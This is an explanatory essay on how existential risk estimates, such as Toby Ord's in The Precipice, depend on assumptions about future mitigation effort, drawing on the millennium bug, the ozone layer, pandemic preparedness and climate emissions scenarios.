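# Business-as-usual assumptions in existential risk estimates and how to account for future responses

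## What an existential risk estimate assumes about future effort

An existential risk estimate is a probability that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe within a stated period, usually a century. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known set of such estimates, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take the form of extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a dystopia from which they never escape. A plague that killed most of the world's people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

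Most of the danger on Ord's list comes from human activity, and people can do something about it. They can fund vaccine research, inspect laboratories, sign arms treaties or decide not to build a technology. These are all forms of mitigation effort, which is the money, work, rules and restraint that a society devotes to lowering a risk. Mitigation effort usually changes over a century, and the effort path is the course it takes. Anyone who estimates the risk over the coming century assumes something about that path, even if they don't state the assumption.

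Effort can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes before the point of no return. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord dates the catastrophe to that point, which may come well before anybody dies. For an asteroid, it would be the last day on which a deflection mission or a food storage programme could still work.

### Averaging over effort paths

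An all-things-considered estimate is a best guess of what will happen, given everything society might do. It is an average over effort paths:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(catastrophe | path) × P(path)

The sum runs over non-overlapping paths that together cover every course effort could take. For each path, the forecaster needs to estimate how likely society is to take it and how likely a catastrophe would be if society did.

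Suppose effort can only stay flat or grow, and the risk over the century is 30% if it stays flat and 10% if it grows. A forecaster who thinks growth is three times as likely as stagnation would estimate the overall risk as 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. A business-as-usual estimate, which holds concern and effort at their present level, would be 30%, because it is conditional on flat effort and leaves out the 75% chance that effort grows.

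Both figures can be correct, because the 30% is a forecast conditional on business as usual and the 15% is a prediction of what will happen. Someone who reads the 30% as a prediction commits what the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, which is underestimating how much people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming. If the forecaster expected effort to decline, the prediction would be higher than the business-as-usual figure.

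### Ord's estimates and the two bullets

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His table breaks it down as follows.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
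| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned artificial intelligence roughly means AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. The "other" entry covers dystopias, nanotechnology and a few stranger possibilities, such as microbes brought back from other planets. The entries add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, which is close enough to 1 in 6 given how heavily Ord rounds.

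Ord presents these estimates as personal judgements. In the caption to the table, he says each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird objects in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that even this sounds too confident for a subject where the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after any amount of research.

Ord breaks some of his estimates into factors. He reaches 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. Neither calculation has a separate factor for effort. The 20% and the 5% already include the effects of safety work, diplomacy and restraint, so a reader cannot isolate those effects.

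The assumption about effort matters little for exploding stars, which nobody can do much about. It matters far more for AI and engineered pandemics, which make up about 70% of the sum of the entries. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these are the two risks where he expects a response. He argued that as the technologies mature, their power will become impossible to ignore, and near misses will alert people to the danger. He also hoped that people already worried about these risks would persuade others before then.

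*The Precipice* states that its figures include this response. Ord writes that many estimates of future risk assume business as usual, with concern and resources staying at today's levels, and that his own estimates would have been "substantially higher" on that assumption. He rejected it because it would overstate the chance that a catastrophe actually happens. In the interview he added a more technical reason. A probability normally means a best guess that something will happen, while a probability conditional on trends continuing is much less clear, because someone has to specify which trends and in what sense. He granted that his own approach is awkward because the estimate must account for whether people follow the advice that comes with it.

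Ord then compares humanity's situation to heading towards a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He suggests that we will probably remove one before it is time to pull the trigger, and might remove the other with real effort. Readers have counted two bullets in six chambers and inferred a business-as-usual risk of about 1 in 3, but in the book Ord writes only that the risk would be "substantially higher". In the interview, he gave "about one in three this century" as his best guess if people carry on mostly ignoring the risks while their power grows. That was a spoken estimate in round numbers, with no table of entries behind it.

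The image is simpler than the averaging formula because it describes only one path, while a prediction has to cover them all. Let *a* be the chance that both bullets stay in, *b* the chance that people remove one, and *c* the chance that they remove both. The average risk is then (2*a* + *b*)/6. For this to equal 1 in 6, 2*a* + *b* must equal 1, and since the three chances also add up to 1, *a* must equal *c*. Ord's two figures therefore fit a world in which people certainly remove one bullet. They also fit a world with a 20% chance that society does nothing more, a 60% chance that it removes one bullet and a 20% chance that it removes both. The average risk is 1 in 6 in both worlds, although society's response is still uncertain in the second.

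Ord also remarked that perhaps 1 in 3 ought to be the headline figure, because it measures the difference in risk between carrying on as now and getting everything right, and so the amount of risk that human choices control. Someone deciding how much effort the whole problem deserves might well prefer that number, but someone asking how likely the catastrophe is should use the 1 in 6.

Ord's 1 in 6 estimate has been quoted as the odds of extinction alone. The Australian Treasury (2026) published a minister's speech that defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors, and then gives 1 in 6 as the odds of it. Ord's figure also covers collapse and dystopia, which people could survive for a long time.

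### Four meanings of business as usual

Ord found business as usual "quite hard to define", and his own wording shows why. The book speaks of levels staying where they are. In the interview he mentioned trends that either hold their level or continue on their trajectory, which are different things whenever the trend is rising. He agreed with Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, that he did not mean doing nothing at all. The phrase can carry at least four meanings:

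- No effort. Everyone working on the risk stops. Hardly anybody expects this, but it is the right baseline for measuring what existing work achieves.
- Today's absolute effort. Budgets and staff stay fixed in real terms. Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, gives the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, as $1.4 million. On this meaning it would still be $1.4 million in 2120.
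- Today's share of a growing economy. Ord puts spending aimed at existential risk below 0.001% of gross world product. If the share holds and the economy grows by 2% a year, the money multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and the convention's budget reaches roughly $10 million.
- Policies already adopted. Laws, treaties and budgets run as written, including their start and expiry dates.

Adopted policy can imply less effort than today as well as more. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord pointed out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, would expire in two years and could not be renewed again. A forecaster who assumed that effort would stay at its 2024 level would have assumed the treaty stayed in force all century, while one who followed adopted policy would have assumed it lapsed in 2026.

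A hypothetical case shows how much the estimates can differ. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive once, fifty years from now. The chance of catastrophe when it arrives is 40% divided by (1 + *E*), where *E* is the mitigation effort at that time as a multiple of today's. The economy grows by 2% a year, so it will be 2.7 times its present size by then. An existing law will double effort within a decade and then hold it at that level.

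| Meaning of business as usual | Effort on arrival (*E*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 40% |
| Today's absolute effort | 1 | 20% |
| Policies already adopted | 2 | 13% |
| Today's share of the economy | 2.7 | 11% |

The danger is the same in every row, and a forecaster could honestly label any of the four figures "business as usual". The highest is nearly four times the lowest, a wider gap than the factor of two between Ord's 1 in 3 and his 1 in 6. Real cases are harder because the 40% would change too. In Ord's own business-as-usual guess, humanity's power escalates but its attention does not, and constant effort becomes less adequate as the danger grows.

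Weighting the rows of the same example gives an all-things-considered estimate. If there is a 10% chance that effort vanishes, 30% that it stays at today's level, 20% that it follows the law and 40% that it keeps pace with the economy, the average risk is 17%. The risk at the average level of effort, an *E* of about 1.8, is only about 14%. That figure is too low because the first units of effort reduce risk the most in this model, so the bad paths add more risk than the good paths take away. A single forecast of effort, even an accurate one, therefore can't replace the average over paths.

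### How a database files the two kinds of estimate

Anyone who compares estimates from different people has to work out which kind each person gave. Michael Aird tried to do this for the whole field in a public spreadsheet (Aird 2020), which has one sheet for unconditional estimates, meaning guesses at what will actually happen, and another for conditional ones. Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates* explains that Aird built it because people kept relying on one informal survey from 2008 and would probably soon rely on Ord in the same way.

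The unconditional sheet lists Ord's 17%, the 2008 survey's median of 19% for extinction before 2100, and the philosopher Will MacAskill's 1% for existential risk in the 21st century. It also includes the cosmologist Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Ord told Lofthouse that he and Rees were estimating different things, since Rees counted collapses from which people might recover. Ord states his assumption about future effort, but the sheet records none for the people who answered the 2008 survey. Some of them may have averaged over what society might do, and others may have assumed the present would continue. Aird warns that it is often hard to tell what an estimator was estimating or what conditions they assumed, so an estimate's place on the unconditional sheet sometimes rests only on Aird's reading of the source.

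The spreadsheet also converts some totals into yearly rates, so Ord's 17% becomes about 0.19% a year. This is a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a year given that none has happened yet. The conversion assumes a constant rate, which suits comparison better than prediction because the hazard rate changes if effort or danger changes over the century.

The conditional sheet is much shorter, with six estimates in the May 2020 version. Five of them depend on an event or a technology, such as Ord's estimate of a 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential. The only one with a condition about effort comes from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley.

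In an August 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, Shah estimated a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, which leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe (Bergal 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*). Shah later supposed that work by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) could halve the risk, which would make the unconditional figure about 5%. Aird lists the two figures on separate sheets. Shah then grew more worried that AI capabilities would advance in a sudden jump, and raised the estimate conditional on no additional intervention to roughly 15% and the unconditional one to roughly 9%. The expected work removes half of the risk in the first pair of estimates and two-fifths in the second.

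Shah called the 5% "very made up", even more so than the 10%. Both figures cover only AI that works against people, not misuse or other kinds of accidents. Though old, they are still a clear example of one person estimating the same danger with and without a particular source of effort. In a third scenario, with surprisingly large extra effort from longtermists, Shah thought the risk might fall from 1 in 20 to only 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, mainly because a good deal of effort would by then be coming anyway.

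Shah's condition matches none of the four meanings of business as usual. It removes one group's contribution and keeps everyone else's, including that of AI developers, whom Shah expected to find and fix safety problems as they arose. According to Shah, Ord liked this way of stating the condition, and it is more definite than "if things go on as they are". But the condition has changed in retelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* traced the 90% through three versions. The interviewer's question assumed no safety research "by us". One report assumed no additional intervention by anyone, while another assumed none by current longtermists and narrowed the outcome to human extinction.

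Shah and Ord each give a 10% estimate for AI risk, but the two aren't directly comparable because Shah's excludes longtermists' work, while Ord's includes whatever response he expects. Ord's estimate should instead be compared with Shah's original 5%, which includes that work. If both also assume that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives this century, Ord's estimate rises to 20% and Shah's rises only slightly. Shah put the resulting difference at about a factor of four.

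### Ord's numbers since 2020

Ord has not published a revised table. In the 2024 talk he said of his figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI that "none of them have moved that far", given that he had mostly rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. He said that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while for both pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

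The talk also distinguishes two reasons an estimate might fall. The first is that humanity had lowered the risk by cutting carbon emissions below the business-as-usual level. The second is that climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the estimated chance of extreme outcomes without any change in the climate itself. In the averaging formula, news about emissions changes the weights on the paths, while news about the climate's sensitivity changes the risk along each path. An all-things-considered estimate should change only when the news is a surprise. If Ord's 2020 estimate already assumed a certain amount of climate action, seeing exactly that amount gave him no reason to lower it.

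Some of what he reported bears directly on how much he had expected people's efforts to reduce the risk. In 2020 he had counted on near misses to prompt the world to act. Covid was such a warning, but by 2024 he judged the reaction weaker than expected, with disappointing spending on defence against future pandemics in Britain and worse in the United States. Funding for work on nuclear arms control had collapsed after the MacArthur Foundation, which provided about 45% of it, withdrew. By contrast, within sixteen months existential risk from AI had gone from an academic concern to a subject of international summits, and the American and British governments had each founded an AI safety institute.

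In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that AI able to match people in all areas could easily be more than a decade away. A later arrival would leave more time for the response that his estimates assume.

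## Why assuming unchanged concern can overstate or understate the risk

A business-as-usual estimate is wrong as a prediction whenever effort changes. The direction of the error depends on whether effort rises or falls and whether effort lowers or raises the risk.

| | Effort lowers the risk | Effort raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Effort rises | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
| Effort falls | Estimate too low | Estimate too high |

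Ord thinks business-as-usual estimates are too high because he expects efforts to reduce risk to grow and to help. These estimates would be too low if funders lost interest in useful work, or if a country built a weapon because it feared a rival's.

Cases where effort falls and the risk falls with it are harder to find, but gain-of-function research may be one. Scientists doing this work make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, partly to prepare for pandemics. Ord was especially worried about it because pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise. If the research does more harm than good and governments cut it back, a forecast that assumes today's level of research overstates the risk. Ord observed in 2024 that the work was continuing much as before. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for its dangerous forms.

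For a small change in effort, the size of the error is roughly

business-as-usual estimate − actual risk ≈ −(change in effort) × (change in risk per unit of effort)

A business-as-usual estimate is too high if later changes in effort lower the risk overall, and too low if they raise it. Several kinds of effort usually change at once, so their effects have to be added together. Suppose the risk would be 10% if effort stayed at today's levels, but more safety research lowers it by 3 percentage points and a faster race to build the technology raises it by 4. The actual risk is then 11%, so the business-as-usual estimate was too low even though concern grew and the safety research worked.

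### Sleepwalk bias and Adams's law

Schubert's short post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) argues that forecasters overstate risk. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin, and the millennium bug. In most or all of these cases, he argues, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it, and the forecasters did not account for that work.

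Schubert gives two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless someone acts. Speakers often switch between the two, and a listener who mistakes a warning for a prediction becomes too pessimistic. Schubert adds that the confusion may be useful, because an unconditional prediction of disaster can alarm people into preventing it.

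He does not think that people always act in time. According to Schubert, they are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when:

- it arrives too fast for them to react;
- they can't easily tell whether it is coming, as with the 2008 financial crisis;
- they can see it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out, especially among voters;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way, as in 1914 or with climate change;
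- the problem is technically harder than they first thought.

A danger that scientists can measure may still fail to move the public, as climate change shows. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2014) suggested that people would have dealt with carbon dioxide by now if it were green and stank. Most people also can barely grasp that turning up a thermostat in New York could affect someone in Malaysia a thousand years later.

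Schubert suspects that forecasters expect about the same amount of sleepwalking for every risk, although the real amount varies greatly between risks. If so, cutting every estimate by the same fraction would be a mistake. He recommends modelling the response to each risk separately.

For existential risk, he treats the bias as a reason to be somewhat less worried, though other reasons could outweigh it. Specialists may share the bias, or they may have thought about the subject enough to overcome it or even overcorrect. He also warns against doing less about these risks because of the bias, since the stakes are enormous, few people work on them, and an optimistic forecast can also defeat itself if people relax on hearing it.

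A commenter on Schubert's post quoted a much stronger claim, the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters", that humanity always avoids a disaster it can see approaching slowly. Schubert replied that his own claim was different because he was describing a bias in forecasts. If forecasters expect 30% of foreseen dangers to end in disaster and 20% do, they have that bias, but Adams's law is false because some of the disasters still happened.

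Adams's examples are also weak. One was that farmers had prevented the famine Thomas Malthus predicted, but commenters objected that Malthus had only said what would happen if population grew without limit. Another was the absence of nuclear war, but the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union fell apart, to almost everyone's surprise, which doesn't really show people foreseeing a disaster and preventing it.

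Slowness can also make a response less likely. American political appointees stay in office for about two years on average. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes in a report on slow threats how these appointees give low priority to damage that builds up over decades.

### The millennium bug

The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the standard example of both an averted disaster and a false alarm. Programmers in the 1960s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were, and 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. Anyone who assumed that concern would stay at that level would have expected more than nine in ten organisations to reach 2000 without a full audit.

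Concern about Y2K then grew. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve accounts unless the clients' critical systems would work in 2000. President Clinton set up a national council in 1998, and the United Nations backed an international centre the next year. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives a worldwide cost estimate of $300–500 billion but says the evidence for it is thin.

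People still disagree about how much this effort lowered the risk. The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Italians repaired only critical systems, yet the country had little trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also had few problems.

Quiggin also uses the year before the deadline as a test. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin argues that the best forecast for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. He would have fixed most systems only when they failed.

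Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, lists faults that engineers caught in time. Without repairs, Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When operators at a Swedish nuclear plant set the clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down. He also lists failures that did occur, including 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries. In Britain, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results because their ages were miscalculated.

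Both men had taken sides before 2000. Thomas's firm sold repairs, and Quiggin had publicly called the problem overblown in 1999.

The comparison with Italy is weaker than it looks. Thomas reproduces figures that put 1999 spending on Y2K at $2.5 billion in Italy and $34 billion in the United States. Adjusted for the number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for the number of computer systems, Italy spent about half as much, at $97 per line against $195. Late starters also benefited from earlier work elsewhere. Suppliers had already corrected their software, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* likewise points out that software patches protected people who had made no preparations.

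Quiggin replies that if countries could copy others' fixes, checking every device can't have been crucial, and Australia should have done what Italy did. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but it concerns the marginal effect, meaning what a little more effort achieves given what others are doing. We can't tell from Italy's experience what would have happened if nobody anywhere had corrected the software. A business-as-usual forecast for the whole world would need to predict that outcome.

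In *Y2K*, a retrospective blog post, Quiggin acknowledges that programmers in large organisations fixed plenty of bugs. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants, headline writers and religious sects exaggerated the threat. The worst forecasts therefore left out much of the response and overstated the damage that would have followed without it. Crediting the response with the whole gap between forecast and outcome would make people seem better at averting disaster than they were.

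Nobody knows how much of the gap each error explains. Quiggin complains that no government evaluated the costs and benefits afterwards, and that Australia accounted for its A$12 billion effort in a self-congratulatory 17-page report. He attributes the scale of the spending to managers' incentives. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and heavy blame if something did, while one who advised a full repair could always say that the repair had worked. Existential risks rarely give individuals such a strong incentive to act.

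### The ozone layer

The effect of the response is clearer for the ozone layer, because scientists can simulate how the atmosphere would have changed without a response. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. Governments agreed to binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

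Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, modelled a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and increased their production by 3% a year. In the model, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

This business-as-usual scenario holds the growth rate of production constant, rather than its level. At 3% a year, production grows about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and nobody in the simulation reacts. In reality, governments that had failed to agree in 1987 might well have agreed later, once the damage became severe. The 67% therefore measures the effect of never responding, which is larger than the effect of this particular treaty.

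Even Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, underestimated the response. He told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work so well and had been naive about the politics.

Later measurements support the model's main conclusion. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Susan Solomon, Peidong Wang and colleagues tested whether ozone was rising in the pattern that a fall in these substances should produce, and concluded that cuts under the protocol had started the recovery. Solomon told MIT News that they were 95% confident the hole was recovering.

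The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the effect of ozone-depleting substances, because the weather also affects it. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex. It is more useful to compare different levels of these substances under the same weather. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman said that the 2026 hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the substances had been at their 2000 level.

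The treaty has lasted. No state has withdrawn from it, according to the review of treaty withdrawals in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). But support for related work is weakening. The network that monitors ozone is shrinking, and the WMO warned that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

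### When concern fades

Governments usually spend heavily on pandemic preparedness after an outbreak, then lose interest as memories fade. Specialists call this pattern panic and neglect. A forecaster who assumes that concern will stay at its present level will get very different estimates of the risk at different points in the cycle.

In a hypothetical twenty-year cycle, people are alert for two years after an outbreak, and the hazard rate is 0.05% a year. They neglect the threat for the other eighteen years, and the rate is 0.2%. Extending the alert-year rate over a century gives a risk of about 5%, while extending the rate from the years of neglect gives 18%. The actual risk over five cycles is 17%. The estimate made just after the outbreak is less than a third of the true figure because it treats a brief peak in concern as permanent.

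Biosecurity specialists expected this pattern after Covid. Ord says they planned to ensure that the new money covered many kinds of pandemic and that nobody could divert it once memories faded. He thinks the panic stage never came. He had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would unite humanity, but Covid united people for only a few months before they split along national and political lines.

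Events since Ord's 2024 talk have been mixed. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States had already announced its withdrawal from the organisation. That August, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The speed of Covid vaccine development, including the first use of mRNA vaccines, was among the improvements that had most impressed Ord.

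Institutions can become less capable even when their budgets hold steady. Ord had a high opinion of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the pandemic, but thought neither lived up to it. He mentions the hypothesis that both had the necessary skills a generation ago and lost them over decades of not needing them. If that is right, a forecaster who assumes that steady spending means steady protection will overestimate the protection.

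Nuclear arms control lost much of its funding when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew, and experts had to leave for other careers. People in the field had helped convince the American government to create New START, which expired in February 2026. A 2020 forecast that assumed funding and treaties would stay the same would have been too optimistic about both. In a field with so few donors, one foundation's change of strategy can matter more than any trend in public concern.

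Government policy on AI can reverse just as quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety was part of the rise in concern that Ord welcomed. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Responses that add danger

Evidence that a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous also shows that it is powerful enough to be worth having. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their warning helped start the American programme, which built the first nuclear weapons, while Germany never came close to building one. A forecaster who expected growing concern about the bomb to reduce the risk would have misjudged the effect of that concern.

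Ord sees something similar in AI. People worried about the dangers of AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies then joined a race in which each has reason to cut corners on safety. In 2023 the race widened to include Microsoft and Google. Ord feared that these larger companies would push their labs into riskier releases, resist useful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system seemed too dangerous. The same burst of attention to AI also led to the government action that he counts as progress.

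It is hard to say how much of this race comes from concern about risk. Some developers want to beat a less careful rival, while others want the profits. A business-as-usual forecast leaves out growth in either motive, but only racing for the first reason is a mitigation effort that has backfired.

Precautions can also lead people to take more risk. Suppose a new safety procedure halves the chance of an accident in each experiment. If laboratories respond by running three times as many experiments, the total risk rises by about half. The total risk rises only if the number of experiments grows by a larger factor than the risk of each one falls. If laboratories ran only one and a half times as many, the total risk would still fall by a quarter. One commenter on Schubert's post suggested that the 2008 crisis was partly caused in this way, because traders who believed that central banks had tamed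 recessions felt free to be reckless.

Some repairs cause damage. According to Thomas, a faulty Y2K fix cut off all the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Other repairs only postponed the problem. Many programmers kept two-digit years and set the software to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which fails for dates after 2019. Thomas says nobody knows how many such systems remain.

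### What the track record can show

Lists of averted disasters, such as Adams's, are a poor sample of past warnings because people remember famous predictions that failed, and writers choose the ones that suit their argument. A commenter on Schubert's post proposed collecting a representative sample of past warnings and checking what became of them, but thought it would be hard.

For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, for example by taking every disaster warning in a set of government reports from one year. They would then ask whether each danger was real, whether people acted, and whether the disaster happened. A response counts as successful only if the danger was real and people acted and escaped it. False alarms can be hard to distinguish from successful responses. Quiggin and Thomas disagreed about which of the two the millennium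 bug was, even though they had access to the records.

Some disasters happened even though people foresaw them. Smoking still kills millions of people a year, more than half a century after doctors established the danger. Another commenter listed cases where people had time to act and failed to use it. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats.

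Schubert asked in reply whether the commenter meant only that people had sleepwalked, or also that observers had wrongly expected them to act. A list of disasters is enough to refute Adams's law, but refuting Schubert would also require showing that forecasts made at the time were too optimistic on average.

The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would be left to write down a failure. Suppose humanity has faced five dangers that would each have killed everyone unless people averted it. If people avert such dangers 90% of the time, the chance of surviving all five is 59%. If they avert them only half the time, the chance is 3%. In either case, any survivors would see five successes out of five. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own existence as evidence that the odds were good. If they may not, they can't use the record to tell whether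 the success rate was 90% or 50%.

Smaller disasters leave people alive to record them, so the record includes failures as well as successes. This makes it better evidence of how people respond to danger, although their response to a financial crisis or a sinking ship may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a threat to everyone.

### Fast and unprecedented risks

A response succeeds only if people notice the danger, decide what to do and carry it out before the point of no return. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol, and about thirteen more before the chemicals responsible peaked in the atmosphere. The damage built up slowly enough that this response came in time, but an equally slow response to a danger that gave five years' notice would have failed.

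Schubert's conditions can be turned into a rough checklist. The entries below are judgements, and those for AI are the least certain.

| Condition for a timely response | Millennium bug | Ozone | Engineered pandemic | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Yes, with a known deadline | Yes, decades | Perhaps only weeks after release | Disputed |
| Danger easy to detect | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Yes, by measurement | Often not before release | Partly |
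| Public attention | High by 1998 | High | Brief after Covid | Rising since 2023 |
| Little conflict or free-riding | Mostly, since firms protected themselves | Yes, after nearly every state joined | No, one group could cause it | No, companies and states compete |
| Known technical fix | Yes | Yes, substitute chemicals | Partial | Incomplete |

Y2K and ozone depletion met nearly all of these conditions, but the two risks that dominate Ord's table meet few of them, so the earlier successes are only weak evidence that these risks will prompt a similar response.

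Covid shows how much the timing of a response matters. The disease appeared in late 2019 and was spreading widely in Britain and the United States by March 2020. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but scientists produced several within one. Even so, Ord puts the eventual death toll at more than 25 million. Against a much deadlier engineered virus, a vaccine that took a year might come too late, so protection would depend much more on measures in place before the outbreak than on the response to it. Such measures include air filtration in shared buildings and routine genetic sequencing of waste water, which could detect an outbreak before anyone had symptoms.

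Unprecedented risks may also never produce the near misses that Ord hoped would alert people. Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss from theory, but governments could also observe it before it became severe. An AI system that people lost control of, or a pathogen unlike any before it, might give no such warning.

Forecasters should therefore consider how suddenly the danger would arrive when deciding how much to rely on later efforts to reduce it, as Rohin Shah did when revising the estimates for AI.

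## What climate scenarios show about business-as-usual baselines

Climate scientists have published scenarios of future emissions since the 1980s, so anyone can now compare the older ones with actual emissions. The best-known baseline, RCP8.5, started as a deliberately extreme case, but many readers came to treat it as a forecast.

### How an emissions scenario works

An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas people might release each year under a set of assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. Researchers feed these assumptions into an integrated assessment model, which simulates the energy system and land use, to get emissions. They then use a climate model to calculate the warming.

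Each scenario is one path in the averaging formula, and the climate model gives the outcome along it. Scenario designers don't supply the formula's other input, the probability that society takes that path. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such probabilities depend on subjective judgements that their field does not widely share. They require only that a scenario be plausible, meaning that it has a non-negligible chance of happening. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt similarly writes in RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that climate scientists speak of "projections" rather than "predictions" because human behaviour is hard to foresee.

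RCP8.5 dates from 2011 and was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that climate modellers adopted as common inputs. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined a large population with slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. Carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, and coal use grows fivefold. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5.

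The scenario includes air pollution policy but no climate policy. Riahi and colleagues included existing and planned air-quality laws up to 2030. After that, they assumed that people would demand cleaner air as they grew richer, with environmental concern starting to rise at an income of $5,000 per person. Readers could not infer this difference between air pollution and climate from the term "business as usual".

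### How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual

When RCP8.5 appeared, global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so continued growth in coal seemed realistic. Even then, RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the available no-policy baselines, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*. Other no-policy baselines had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways.

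The "business as usual" label came partly from the scenario's developers. Kummer (2015) quotes Riahi and colleagues calling it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". Hausfather and colleagues also blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. A reader may take "baseline" to mean the course the world is on when a modeller means a reference case without climate policy.

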